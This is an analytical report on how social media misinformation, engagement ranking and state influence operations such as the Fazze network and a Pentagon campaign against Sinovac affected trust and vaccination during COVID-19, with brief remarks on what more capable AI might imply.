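# Social media, lost trust and the COVID-19 response, and what they imply for more capable AI

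## The claim and the terms needed to test it

COVID-19, a respiratory disease that first appeared in China in late 2019, had killed more than a million people in the United States by the middle of 2022. For most of the first year no vaccine existed, and governments relied on advice and rules about keeping apart, wearing masks and staying at home when ill. People read and argued about that advice partly on social media, platforms such as Facebook and Twitter (now X) where users publish to one another and software picks much of what each of them sees. False claims about the virus and the vaccines also circulated there. Over the same period, trust in health agencies fell, and Americans split by party over masks and vaccines.

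Many officials and researchers claim that social media weakened the public health response to COVID-19. They say it spread misinformation, deepened political division and lowered trust in health agencies, so fewer people followed the agencies' advice and more people died. If they are right, more capable AI may weaken the response to the next crisis even more, because it can produce persuasive text cheaply and talk with millions of people one at a time.

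Official sources support the first half of the claim. In the U.S. Surgeon General's *Confronting Health Misinformation* (2021), Vivek Murthy wrote that misinformation had led people to decline vaccines, reject masks and distancing, and take unproven treatments. The World Health Organization (WHO) writes in *Infodemic* that a glut of mixed information breeds mistrust of health authorities and can lengthen an outbreak. *Tackling misinformation during crisis* (2020), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, blames inaccurate information and the silencing of important sources for a slower response. Elizabeth Seger's *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (2026) extends the argument to AI, drawing on workshops in which 30 experts worked through four invented crises. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts,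 one anonymous respondent attributed millions of potential deaths to differences of opinion during COVID-19 but did not show how they reached that figure.

None of this is measurement, and some of the same sources complicate the claim. Murthy also wrote that misinformation flourishes where division and distrust already exist, which would make distrust a cause of its spread as well as a result. WHO's *Working together to tackle the infodemic* (2020) listed delayed, unclear and inconsistent communication among the threats to trust. *The Lancet Commission on rethinking misinformation, health, and human security* (2026) treats the pandemic as having worsened an existing trend.

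### Why a health agency depends on its public

A risk institution is a body whose work lowers the chance or the harm of a disaster. Examples include nuclear safety regulators and public health agencies such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They differ in how much they depend on the public's cooperation. A nuclear regulator can inspect a reactor and order its owner to shut it down, whatever nearby residents believe about radiation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the CDC could study the virus and publish guidance, but it relied on states, employers and some 330 million individuals to act on that guidance.

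Suppose a vaccine prevents 90% of deaths among those who take it, and everyone faces the same risk. If 70% of people take it, it prevents 63% of the deaths that would otherwise occur. Each ten-point drop in uptake lowers that figure by nine points, even though the vaccine works as well as before. Masks and distancing depend even more on other people, because part of the benefit of a mask goes to whoever stands nearby. The researchers at CSER argue more generally that people are less likely to act together when they disagree about the nature of a crisis or about whether a response works.

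Governments can compel as well as advise, and during the pandemic they closed schools and borders and ordered people to wear masks. Compulsion makes governments less dependent on people's consent, but they still need some of it. In *How to Treat the Disinformation ‘Virus’ Undermining Health and Democracy*, Health Policy Watch reported an extreme case from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where angry residents attacked and burned tents for Ebola patients at one hospital three times in a week. It attributed the attacks to misinformation and mistrust.

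The comparison with the nuclear regulator also limits how far COVID-19 can serve as a precedent, which applies most directly to institutions that work through the public's cooperation. The comparison also suggests measuring social media's effect on trust and conduct, since false posts harmed the CDC only if they changed one or the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes from AI to catastrophe, similarly argues that an assessment of information disorder should look at its effect on coordination and response, because the quantity of synthetic content is a poor measure of harm.

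### Infodemic, misinformation and related terms

David Rothkopf coined the word "infodemic" in *When the Buzz Bites Back* (2003), published in the Washington Post during the outbreak of SARS, an earlier coronavirus disease. He used it to describe a few facts, mixed with fear, speculation and rumour, that modern technology spread around the world with effects far out of proportion to the disease. Most of his examples are of people overreacting. In parts of Guangdong, where vinegar was rumoured to work as a disinfectant, a bottle that normally cost 50 cents sold for as much as $18.

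WHO's *Novel Coronavirus(2019-nCoV) Situation Report* (2020) of 2 February adopted the word "infodemic" when WHO knew of 14,557 confirmed cases worldwide, including eight in the United States. It defined an infodemic as an over-abundance of information, some of it accurate and some not, that makes trustworthy guidance hard to find. By 2021 the usual complaint had reversed, and people were said to be doing too little, above all by refusing vaccines. WHO's current description also includes confusion, risky behaviour and mistrust as effects of an infodemic. A definition that includes the harm cannot be used to test whether the harm occurred, so this report uses the narrower sense of an overabundance of accurate and inaccurate information during a health emergency. In the spring of 2020, for example, anyone wondering whether to wear a mask faced official advice that had just changed, unreviewed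 research papers, sewing patterns and warnings that masks starve the wearer of oxygen, all at the same time.

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intention of the person who spreads it. A clear example is the story that COVID-19 vaccines contained microchips, which appears in CIDRAP's *Study*, a report by an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota. Murthy's definition adds that information should be judged by the best available evidence at the time, and the Society for Public Health Education kept that wording in SOPHE's *Combating Mis- and Dis-information in Public Health Education* (2026). The wording matters because, in a fast-moving emergency, new evidence can show within months that a reasonable statement was wrong. It also separates misinformation from disagreement with an agency, whose advice can lag behind the evidence.

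Disinformation is misinformation spread to deceive. For example, Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake accounts, posing as Filipinos, to cast doubt on a Chinese vaccine. Intent matters when deciding whom to blame and how to respond, but it makes much less difference to readers, who may put off a vaccination just as readily because of a relative's honest mistake. Murthy noted that many people who share misinformation are only raising a concern or looking for an answer.

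Vaccine-sceptical content is broader than either, because it covers any content, true or false, that gives readers a reason to doubt a vaccine. The best-known COVID-19 example is a 2021 Chicago Tribune headline, "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". The doctor had died, and the article acknowledged that the cause was uncertain. But the headline alone suggested that the vaccine had killed him, and MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) points out that most people who see a link on social media never open it.

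Flagged content means posts and links that a platform's fact-checkers have rated false or misleading. Facebook's fact-checkers gave the Tribune story neither rating, so it was not flagged content. It is harder to say whether the story was misinformation. Murthy's definition includes the word "misleading", and the headline arguably was. Much of the dispute over how much harm misinformation did depends on whether such stories count. Someone who counts only flagged falsehoods and someone who also counts the Tribune headline can study the same Facebook feed, agree on every fact, and reach opposite conclusions.

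### From a post to a death

For online content to cause a death, several things have to happen in order. Somebody produces the content, and a platform shows it to people. Some of them believe it, or at least come to doubt what they believed before. Some of those people then act differently, for instance by skipping a vaccination, and this leads to an infection or a death that would not otherwise have happened. The sequence can stop at any point. A reader may scroll past the Tribune headline, worry about it but get vaccinated anyway, or refuse the vaccine and never be exposed to the virus.

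The middle of this chain has a simple arithmetic, which treats persuasion as a dose:

*total effect = people exposed × exposures per person × persuasive effect per exposure*

Exposure here means seeing a piece of content. The persuasive effect is the change in belief, intention or behaviour that one exposure causes, in percentage points. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand used the same idea in their 2024 *Science* study of Facebook, where they defined impact as exposure combined with persuasive influence.

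Their figures for flagged links, as CIDRAP reported them, show how the formula works. Flagged links about the vaccine drew 8.7 million views in the first three months of 2021, which is the product of the first two terms. Posts with false claims lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying these figures gives about 130,000 people who no longer intended to get the vaccine, or a little under 0.06 percentage points per user across Facebook's roughly 233 million US users. The researchers used a separate prediction for each link and got 0.05.

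The formula is an approximation that can overstate or understate the damage. It counts the tenth view of a headline the same as the first, though repetition might weaken the effect, or strengthen it by making the claim feel familiar and therefore true. It also applies an average effect to an audience that isn't typical. If the people who see the most vaccine-sceptical content have already decided against the vaccine, their intention to get it can't fall much further, and the formula overstates the damage. It may also do so because a "view" can be a link someone scrolled past on a phone, whereas survey volunteers have usually read the headline. But it may understate the damage because people repeat what they have read to friends who never saw the post, and no platform counts those exposures.

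It leaves out two larger things: the intention-behaviour gap and slow damage to trust. Its output in this example is a change in what people say they will do, so we need separate evidence on how that differs from what they then do. If years of hostile posts lower trust in the CDC, the harm may appear when people ignore its advice on a different matter, even though no single post had a measurable effect.

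### Four kinds of evidence

A correlation shows that two things go together. For example, people who share false claims about vaccines are less likely to be vaccinated. Such data describe real behaviour and can cover the whole chain, including deaths, but they cannot show what causes what. The false claims may have discouraged people from getting the vaccine, people who had already refused it may have looked for reasons, or a third factor such as party loyalty may explain both. Allen told MIT Sloan that most earlier research on misinformation and vaccine refusal had shown only correlations.

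In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign volunteers to see different content and then ask them all the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike, so a difference in their answers must come from the content or from luck, which a large sample keeps small. Allen, Watts and Rand showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and asked whether they intended to get vaccinated. They then used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 links that had circulated widely on Facebook. This method gives strong evidence about how content changes beliefs, but little about what people do after the survey. Writers can easily skip that step. Murthy's advisory, for example, states flatly that misinformation led people to decline vaccines, but supports this with a study in which brief exposure made people less likely to *want* one.

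A field experiment also assigns people at random, but it takes place in ordinary life and measures what they do. A health agency might randomly pick half of a group of counties, show Facebook users there a doctor's video about the vaccine, and compare vaccination records between the two halves a month later. Field experiments give the best evidence on whether seeing a message changes what people do, and with enough people they can also measure effects on infections. But no ethics committee would let researchers expose an unsuspecting public to vaccine falsehoods, so field experiments test reminders and corrections. Researchers therefore have to infer how much harm the falsehoods did from how much good the corrections do, and the two need not be equal.

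A natural experiment, in which exposure varied for reasons unrelated to the outcome, can help fill that gap. For example, a cable company might give a news channel a low number in one town and a high number in the next for technical reasons, and viewers tend to watch low-numbered channels more. If vaccination then differs between otherwise similar towns, the channel is a likely cause. Researchers can use this method to detect harm in people's actual behaviour. Its weakness is that it assumes the source of the variation affected health only through exposure, which researchers can make plausible but seldom prove.

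### The United States from 2020 to 2022

The coverage figures below come from CDC counts and are rounded shares of the whole population. The primary series was two doses of most vaccines and one of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine.

| Date | Event | At least one dose | Primary series |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | CDC advises healthy people against wearing masks | – | – |
| 3 April 2020 | CDC advises the public to wear cloth face coverings | – | – |
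| 11 December 2020 | Food and Drug Administration authorises the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, for emergency use | – | – |
| 19 April 2021 | All adults are now eligible in every state | 40% | about 25% |
| Early July 2021 | The Delta variant causes most new infections | 55% | 47% |
| Late December 2021 | The Omicron variant causes most new infections | 73% | 62% |
| End of 2022 | | 81% | 69% |

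The one-dose figures are probably somewhat high, because the CDC's records sometimes counted a later dose from a different provider as somebody's first.

Any estimate of what online content did depends on the dates it covers. Until April 2021, supply and eligibility rules held vaccination down, so low coverage in those months is weak evidence about persuasion. The Facebook data of Allen and her colleagues end in March, before most states had opened vaccination to every adult, so many people whose intentions a headline might have changed could not yet act on them. From late spring, most adults who wanted a dose could get one, and refusal began to matter more. Delta then made refusal more dangerous, since it spread faster than earlier variants and the vaccines still protected well against severe illness. Omicron also infected many vaccinated people, so from that winter on, skipping vaccination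 affected a person's risk of death more than their risk of infection.

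## How false and misleading claims reached people on the platforms

Much of the misinformation of early 2020 began as real material that somebody had twisted or relabelled. *Types, sources, and claims of COVID-19 misinformation*, a study from the Reuters Institute at Oxford, found this in 59% of 225 claims that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading between January and March. One post blamed coronavirus panic buying for a supermarket shelf that was empty except for vegan food, but the photograph was taken in Texas in 2017, before a hurricane. Another 38% of the claims were complete fabrications. None of the claims used a deepfake, and ordinary people posted most of them.

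### Who produced the claims

By early 2021, the false and misleading claims had shifted to vaccines. John Gregory of NewsGuard, a firm that tracks online misinformation, told PolitiFact that most of the pages he saw spreading vaccine myths had spread health misinformation for years.

Facebook studied its users' doubts about vaccines but did not publish the results. Dwoskin (2021), in *Massive Facebook study on users' doubt in vaccines finds a small group*, described the study from documents that the Washington Post had obtained. The company's data scientists divided US users, groups and pages into 638 segments, and software tagged posts and comments that might make people hesitate about a vaccine. Ten segments contained half of the tagged content. In the most hesitant segment, 111 users produced half of the tagged content.

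The ten segments, out of 638, could have held far more than 1.6% of users, because a segment could contain 3 million people or more. Ten segments of 3 million would hold 30 million people, or about 13% of Facebook's US users. The figure of 111 people is more striking, but it describes a single segment. The tag also covered honest comments, such as one from someone whose side effects were worse than expected, so those 111 people were not necessarily spreading falsehoods.

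*The Disinformation Dozen*, a report by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, made the well-known claim that twelve people and their organisations, among them Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Joseph Mercola, accounted for up to 65% of anti-vaccine content on Facebook and Twitter. The group chose the twelve for their large followings and high output. It then checked how much of a sample of content, which users had posted or shared 812,000 times between 1 February and 16 March 2021, came from them. The 65% figure mostly reflects Facebook, which had about 85% of those posts and shares. The twelve accounted for up to 73% of them on Facebook and up to 17% on Twitter.

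Facebook rejected the campaigners' analysis of twelve people said to be spreading vaccine misinformation. In *How We're Taking Action Against Vaccine Misinformation Superspreaders*, Bickert (2021), who ran the company's content policy, objected that the Facebook analysis rested on 483 pieces of content from 30 groups, some with as few as 2,500 members, and that the campaigners had not explained how they picked the groups or decided what was anti-vaccine. Bickert said the twelve accounted for about 0.05% of all views of vaccine-related content. In Tech Policy Press' *Fact Checking Facebook's Latest Disinformation Campaign*, the campaigners answered that nobody had claimed removing twelve people would solve the whole problem, and that Facebook still enforced its rules inconsistently.

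The figures of 73% and 0.05% measure different things. The campaigners counted posts and shares of anti-vaccine content, while Bickert counted views of all content about vaccines, including posts from health agencies. If the twelve had also drawn 73% of the views of anti-vaccine content, then by Bickert's figure all anti-vaccine content would have drawn only about 0.07% of views of vaccine content, which is hard to believe. The 30 groups were probably unusually devoted to the twelve. Bickert's figure also has weaknesses. She gave neither the period it covered nor the data behind it, and Facebook had by then removed more than three dozen of the twelve's pages, groups and accounts. The internal study is better evidence that production was concentrated, because Facebook could examine its whole US platform and was not trying to win a public argument with the result.

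### Politicians and the press

Politicians, celebrities and other public figures made or spread 20% of the false claims in the Oxford sample but drew 69% of the likes, shares and comments. The researchers could find engagement data for only 145 items, and public figures accounted for 15% of those, so the 69% comes from about 22 items. A few very popular posts could have changed that percentage a lot.

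A larger study, *Coronavirus misinformation* by Evanega, Lynas and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion by a weaker method. The researchers, most of them at Cornell University or a media analysis firm, searched 38 million English-language articles published between 1 January and 26 May 2020. They found that 1.1 million of them, or 2.9%, spread, amplified or reported on misinformation about the pandemic. Of these, 37.9% mentioned Donald Trump, whom the researchers called probably the largest driver of the infodemic. The most common subject was miracle cures, with more articles than the ten other themes combined. Coverage of these cures peaked on 24 April with reports of Trump's remarks about using disinfectants inside the body.

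Those counts measure how often articles mentioned Trump, including reports that his disinfectant idea was dangerous, so they don't show how often an article misled anyone. The researchers classed 16.4% of the articles as fact-checks. Even if all of those were about Trump, some 240,000 articles mentioning him would remain, about a fifth of the total, but many of them may have been straight news reports. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Study Identifies Trump as the Single Largest Driver of COVID-19 Misinformation* (2020) reported that the team published before peer review was complete.

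Twitter data from the first weeks of the pandemic also suggest that prominent accounts mattered. Gallotti, Valle and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the risks of "infodemics" in response to COVID-19 epidemics*, collected 112 million messages in 64 languages, sent between late January and 10 March. They rated the links in them by the reliability of the website and calculated an Infodemic Risk Index:

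*index = followers summed over messages linking to unreliable sites ÷ followers summed over all messages with a rated link*

The index runs from 0 to 1. It weights each message by the sender's followers, so one message from an account with 10 million followers counts as much as 10,000 messages from accounts with 1,000 each. In the United States, most of the risk came from verified accounts, which at the time belonged mainly to public figures, journalists and organisations. In Italy, it came mostly from unverified accounts, and the risk fell sharply when the country reported its first locally acquired cases. The index also tended to fall worldwide as cases rose. The American figure had stayed roughly constant, but the data ended before most of the country had seen an outbreak.

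Some of the misleading material on social media would have reached people anyway, which complicates the case against the platforms. Trump made the disinfectant remarks at a televised press conference, and newspapers and broadcasters would have reported them without Facebook. The Chicago Tribune would also have published its story about the doctor who died after his vaccination. An estimate of a platform's effect should therefore count only the exposure it added. That addition may be large, since people saw the Tribune headline in feeds without opening the article, but it is smaller than the total number of views. Evanega placed some of the blame on the press, telling reporters in remarks carried by the Miami Herald that the media amplify prominent people even when they are wrong.

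### How engagement ranking selected posts

A platform has far more posts available than any user will read, so software chooses. When someone opens Facebook, it gathers candidates from friends, groups and pages, along with some from strangers. For each candidate it predicts how likely this user is to react in various ways, and it places the posts with the highest scores at the top. In simplified form:

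*score = sum over actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)*

Suppose a platform's ranking formula gives a like 1 point and a share 10. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a share scores 0.25. A post with a 15% chance of a like but only a 0.5% chance of a share scores 0.20, so it appears lower. The formula doesn't measure accuracy. Platforms can add a penalty for posts that fact-checkers have rated false, but an alarming story that nobody has checked is still ranked by the reactions it is likely to get.

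Ranking posts by engagement favours misinformation only where it draws more reactions than reliable news. In *The COVID-19 social media infodemic*, Cinelli, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2020) measured reactions on several platforms, using more than 8 million posts and comments from 1 January to 14 February 2020. They divided the average number of reactions to a post from a questionable news outlet by the average for a reliable one, so a ratio above 1 means that questionable posts drew more reactions on average.

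| Platform | Reactions to questionable posts ÷ reactions to reliable posts |
|---|---|
| Gab | 3.9 |
| Twitter | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 0.55 |
| YouTube | 0.35 |

Only Gab, a lightly moderated network with a mostly far-right audience, gave questionable outlets an advantage. The ratio reflects audiences as well as software, because a well-known newspaper starts with more followers than an obscure website. It also covers a period when few people outside China had reason to fear the virus, long before vaccines were available.

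The same researchers borrowed the basic reproduction number, or R0, from epidemiology to describe how quickly new users began posting about COVID-19, and found values above 1 on all five platforms they studied. These values describe the growth of all talk about the virus, not how contagious misinformation was. Posts from questionable and reliable outlets grew in step.

*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on how recommendation software affects what people see. It concluded that the software, on average, steers people towards more moderate content and offers extreme content mainly to those who have looked for it. David Rothschild, a co-author, told Undark (*Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?*, 2024) that people who come to YouTube for baking videos and end up on Nazi websites are very rare. The review is good evidence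 against the idea that software draws uninterested people into extremism, but it is weaker evidence about vaccines, because a nervous parent may search for side effects in good faith and then be shown a steady supply of frightening stories.

### Groups, reposts and private messages

Ranking determines what appears in a feed, but users post the material and share it. *Plandemic*, a 24-minute film full of false claims about the pandemic, appeared on YouTube on 4 May 2020 and gained millions of views across YouTube, Twitter and Facebook before most video sites removed it. Dwoskin reports that, according to outside researchers, Facebook groups devoted to QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, were influential in spreading it. An internal Facebook study later found a significant overlap between QAnon communities and vaccine-sceptical ones.

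Groups also change how people receive a claim. Facebook's researchers thought that other users could counter some hesitant comments in a community with a range of opinions. In small groups where such comments were common, they feared that members mostly reinforced each other's existing beliefs. Such groups could do more harm if some members were still undecided, and a study described in GW Today's *New Map Reveals Distrust in Health Expertise Is Winning Hearts and Minds* suggests that some were. It covered Facebook communities with nearly 100 million users during the 2019 measles outbreak. According to Newsweek's *The anti-vaxxers are winning the battle on Facebook* (2020), it found that anti-vaccination pages attracted undecided users better than pro-science pages did. The study mapped how communities connected, but did not measure what each member read.

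Reposting of misinformation on Twitter was as concentrated as its production on Facebook. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* cites a finding by Grinberg and colleagues that 0.1% of users accounted for 80% of the misinformation circulating on Twitter during the 2016 US election.

Researchers know least about how claims spread through private messages. The Oxford team could not follow claims into closed groups or messaging apps, which it thought probably carried a significant amount of what ordinary people produced. A false cure shared in family chats would barely appear in public data, so estimates based on public posts miss an unknown amount of exposure.

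### How much ordinary users saw

Budak and her colleagues argue that the typical user saw very little misinformation. They report that untrustworthy websites made up 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election, and between 0.1% and 4.4% of web traffic in the United States, Britain, France and Germany from 2017 to 2021. A small minority accounted for most of the exposure. Less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019. Budak and her colleagues say such people usually have strong motives to seek it out.

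Other researchers think this picture is too reassuring. In the week that the review appeared in *Nature*, the journal also published *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think* (Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2024), which replied to critics of misinformation research and called the fight against misinformation urgent. Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2025) addressed the argument directly in *Why misinformation must not be ignored*. They reject the claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it has no causal influence on behaviour, and they worry most that policymakers will conclude that misinformation can safely be ignored.

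Budak and her colleagues do not draw that conclusion. They want platforms held responsible for the small group with heavy exposure, and they accept that a tiny percentage of billions of users is still a lot of people. Much of the dispute is therefore about emphasis, but the method of counting misinformation also matters. Most of the studies in the review classify whole websites. They would count the Chicago Tribune's headline about the dead doctor as reliable news, because no list of untrustworthy sites would include that newspaper. The reviewers acknowledge this error and the opposite one, which is counting the many true stories on untrustworthy sites as misinformation.

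For COVID-19, the low figures are convincing evidence about visits to notorious websites. They are much weaker evidence about vaccine-sceptical content as a whole, and most of them predate the vaccines. In the documents that Dwoskin saw, Facebook's own researchers worried that content expressing vaccine hesitancy might be doing substantial harm even when it broke no rules.

### Why engagement, views and reach give different pictures

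*Engagement* counts reactions such as likes, comments and shares. *Views* count how often a post appears on a screen. *Reach* counts the people who saw the post at least once. These three measures can differ widely.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, each person sees 100 posts about vaccines in a month. Ten are committed vaccine opponents who each see 80 false posts and react to half of them. Another 200 each see one false post and scroll past it. Everyone reacts to one in every hundred accurate posts.

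| Measure | False posts | All posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 400 reactions | 1,390 reactions | 29% |
| Views | 1,000 views | 100,000 views | 1% |
| Reach | 210 people | 1,000 people | 21% |

A journalist could accurately report that false posts drew nearly a third of engagement with vaccine posts, the platform that they made up 1% of views, and a campaigner that they reached one person in five. None of these figures would show that ten people received 80% of the views of false posts.

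Posts can reach many people and still be a small share of what those people see. Facebook estimated that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, and the press repeated this widely. Budak and her colleagues point out that the same posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in Facebook's news feed. A sequel to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *The Disinformation Dozen* estimated that false and misleading content from the twelve people named in that report got up to 29 million views in a month, but this figure means little without the total number of views on the platforms.

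Platforms rarely publish how many people view a post, so outside researchers have often measured engagement instead, which tends to exaggerate how much misinformation people see. In one American study that Budak and her colleagues cite, fake news sites received 7.0% of clicks on links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times, but only 2.5% of clicks in representative data. *Socioeconomic Determinants of the COVID-19 Infodemic* (2026) distinguishes exposure from engagement, using separate indices for exposure to unreliable news on Twitter, interactions with it, and its share of all the links that users posted. But its exposure index estimates views from follower counts, and many followers never see a given message.

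None of the three measures is enough to estimate persuasion. If the ten committed opponents in the example had already ruled out vaccination, most of the lost vaccinations would be among the 200 people who saw only one post.

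## Campaigns by governments against rival vaccines

Private citizens, politicians and newspapers produced most of the misleading claims described so far. Governments also attacked COVID-19 vaccines, usually those made by rival countries, and some did so in secret.

An influence operation is a coordinated campaign, often with hidden sponsorship, to change opinion in a target population. The sponsor of a vaccine operation usually has little interest in the disease, but may want to sell its own vaccine or stop a rival from gaining goodwill by donating vaccines. Its staff or contractors create accounts that pose as local people, or pay real people who already have an audience. They choose a message that exploits an existing worry, such as a religious ban or a recent medical scandal, and post it while regulators or the public are still making up their minds. As with any other posts, people who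 see these may not believe them or act on them. A secret operation can also do harm later if people find out that a government deceived them.

### The Fazze network

In late 2020, fake Facebook accounts appeared whose owners claimed to live in India. They first posted about Indian food and Hollywood actors, then began attacking AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. Facebook's *July 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) linked them to Fazze, a marketing agency that worked mainly from Russia and belonged to a firm registered in Britain. The BBC, which had investigated Fazze a month earlier, named the parent company as AdNow. Facebook removed 65 Facebook accounts and 243 Instagram accounts but did not find out who had hired Fazze, so the evidence does not connect the campaign to the Russian government.

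AstraZeneca's vaccine uses a harmless version of a chimpanzee virus to carry genetic material into human cells. Fazze's operators claimed the vaccine would turn people into chimpanzees, and illustrated this with scenes from the 1968 film *Planet of the Apes*. They also wrote petitions accusing AstraZeneca of manipulating its trial data. Most of the posts appeared in mid-December, while India was considering whether to authorise the vaccine. In eight days, about 10,000 Instagram posts carried the campaign's hashtags. The operation's Instagram posts drew around 1,000 likes, roughly one for every ten posts. On three of those days, most of the posts with Portuguese hashtags had memes in Hindi.

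In May 2021 the operators returned with a 12-page document that they said hackers had stolen from AstraZeneca. A table in it purported to show that Pfizer's vaccine had a much higher "casualty rate" than others. BBC journalists found that somebody had assembled the table from different sources and taken the figures out of context. The operators published three articles about the supposed leak within about 90 minutes. Five days later more articles appeared on other sites, citing the first three, so anyone who looked up the claim would have found several websites that seemed to confirm it.

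Fazze also emailed people with large followings on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, sent them talking points and reportedly offered 2,000 euros. Anyone it emailed could make the offer public, and one French and one German influencer did so instead of accepting. A Brazilian influencer posted the material, and Fazze probably recruited a YouTuber in India as well. Both deleted their posts when journalists contacted them. Facebook does not say how many people Fazze approached, so we cannot calculate from its report what share refused. Ben Nimmo, who led Facebook's investigation, told reporters that the operation had failed because it relied on influencers, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site.

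The campaign's own accounts reached few people. About 24,000 accounts followed one or more of the Instagram profiles, the English petition gained about 550 signatures and the Hindi one fewer than 900. These figures exclude the influencers' audiences. Only the influencers' posts attracted attention, which Facebook described as limited.

### Russian and Chinese state media

Russian and Chinese officials also attacked Western vaccines openly. The European External Action Service (EEAS, 2021), the EU's diplomatic service, collected examples from December 2020 to April 2021. The examples came from state broadcasters, diplomats' social media accounts, sympathetic websites and the official Twitter account of Sputnik V, Russia's vaccine. Pro-Kremlin outlets accused the European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the EU, of deliberately delaying its review of Sputnik V. In Ukraine, they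 accused the government of genocide for refusing to buy the vaccine.

Much of this material was selective rather than invented. Outlets in both countries publicised deaths after Pfizer vaccinations in Norway and Spain without the context needed to judge whether the vaccine had caused them. Chinese outlets stressed allergic reactions to Pfizer's vaccine and contrasted its new mRNA technology with the older method behind China's own vaccines. When reports emerged in March 2021 of rare blood clots after AstraZeneca vaccinations, Russian state media covered the story so heavily that they barely mentioned Pfizer for the rest of the month. The clots were a legitimate concern that ordinary news organisations also reported, so it is very hard to say how much doubt the Russian coverage added.

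The wish to sell vaccines seems to explain this pattern better than hostility to vaccination does. Russian outlets promoted Sputnik V while saying little about Chinese vaccines. In Belarus, they mocked Western vaccines at first, then began to support vaccination and curb anti-vaccine messages once vaccination had become a priority for both governments. But their audiences did not necessarily distinguish between brands, and the EEAS thought the disinformation had spread mistrust of all vaccines.

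The EEAS did not measure that effect. It counted more than 100 new examples of pro-Kremlin disinformation about vaccination in the first months of 2021, but not how many people saw them. The EEAS was also the diplomatic service of one side in the dispute, and it warned that its report was not a complete overview. Moscow and Beijing denied the accusations, according to *EU report accuses Russia, China of sowing mistrust in Western vaccines*, a news story in the Philippine Daily Inquirer.

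### The Pentagon's campaign against Sinovac

The best-documented secret campaign by a government was the US military's, which included the fake Filipino accounts mentioned earlier. It ran from the spring of 2020 to mid-2021. Reuters, in *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), reported that the campaign disparaged Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines, above all Sinovac's. Reuters reporters interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, contractors and researchers, and examined the accounts.

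China had promised to share its vaccines with developing countries, while the United States was vaccinating Americans first. Chinese officials had also suggested, without evidence, that an American soldier had brought the virus to Wuhan. Jonathan Braga, the general who commanded US special operations forces in the Pacific, wanted to hit back. At least six senior State Department officials objected that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear. The military could ignore them because a secret 2019 order let commanders bypass diplomats in psychological operations against China and Russia. One officer told Reuters that the team had not considered public health and was looking at "how we could drag China through the mud".

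Soldiers and contractors in Tampa, Florida, ran the accounts used in the Philippine operation. Reuters found at least 300 Twitter accounts that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation, nearly all created in the summer of 2020. They used a Tagalog slogan that means "China is the virus". One tweet from July 2020 said that COVID-19 and the vaccine both came from China and told readers not to trust China.

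In Central Asia and the Middle East, the US military claimed that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin, which would put off many Muslims. Sinovac said its vaccine contained nothing from pigs, and many Islamic authorities held that a vaccine with gelatin would be permissible anyway because it saved lives. Twitter's investigators traced more than 150 fake accounts to US Central Command, which oversees operations in those regions, and to its contractors.

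In the summer of 2020, Facebook warned the Pentagon that Facebook's staff had easily spotted the military's fake accounts. The Pentagon promised to stop spreading COVID-19 propaganda, but the campaign continued. Facebook then complained to the new Biden administration, and in the spring of 2021 the National Security Council ordered the military to stop. Reuters found anti-vaccine posts from as late as April 2021 and other deceptive messages about COVID-19 from that summer.

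On the day Reuters reported the campaign, the Pentagon defended its decision to run it, according to Military.com's *Pentagon Stands by Secret Anti-Vaccination Disinformation Campaign in Philippines After Reuters Report* (2024). Eleven days later, a document recounting its reply to the Philippine government included an admission of "some missteps", according to Reuters's *U.S. told Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024). The document also confirmed that the military had questioned the safety and efficacy of Sinovac's vaccine in messages to Filipinos, and gave August 2021 as the end date. A spokesman denied that the military was responsible for the Philippine posts Reuters had quoted and would not say whether contractors had run the accounts, so it remains unclear who was responsible for those posts.

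### Did the campaign lower vaccination in the Philippines?

By June 2021, only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, and President Rodrigo Duterte was threatening to jail people who refused. Fulcrum's *The Pentagon’s Disinformation War*, a commentary, argues that the campaign "likely exacerbated" the country's difficulties, but Reuters could not determine how many people had seen the posts or whether any had died as a result.

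Vaccination in the Philippines began only in March 2021, when rich countries had already bought much of the world's supply, so some of the shortfall was due to a lack of doses. A scare over a dengue vaccine introduced in 2016 had also damaged Filipinos' confidence in vaccines generally, and many already distrusted China because of its conduct in the South China Sea. The military chose its message because of this existing distrust, so the message's own effect is difficult to isolate.

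*Topic Modeling, Clade-assisted Sentiment Analysis, and Vaccine Brand Reputation Analysis* (2021) examined Facebook comments from 2021 on 50 posts from the Philippine health department's vaccination campaign. Sinovac's vaccine, AstraZeneca's and Sputnik V all had negative associations. The last two aren't Chinese, so anti-Chinese propaganda probably doesn't explain their poor reputations. However, only people who feel strongly enough to write comment on official posts, so we can't infer from these comments what most Filipinos thought.

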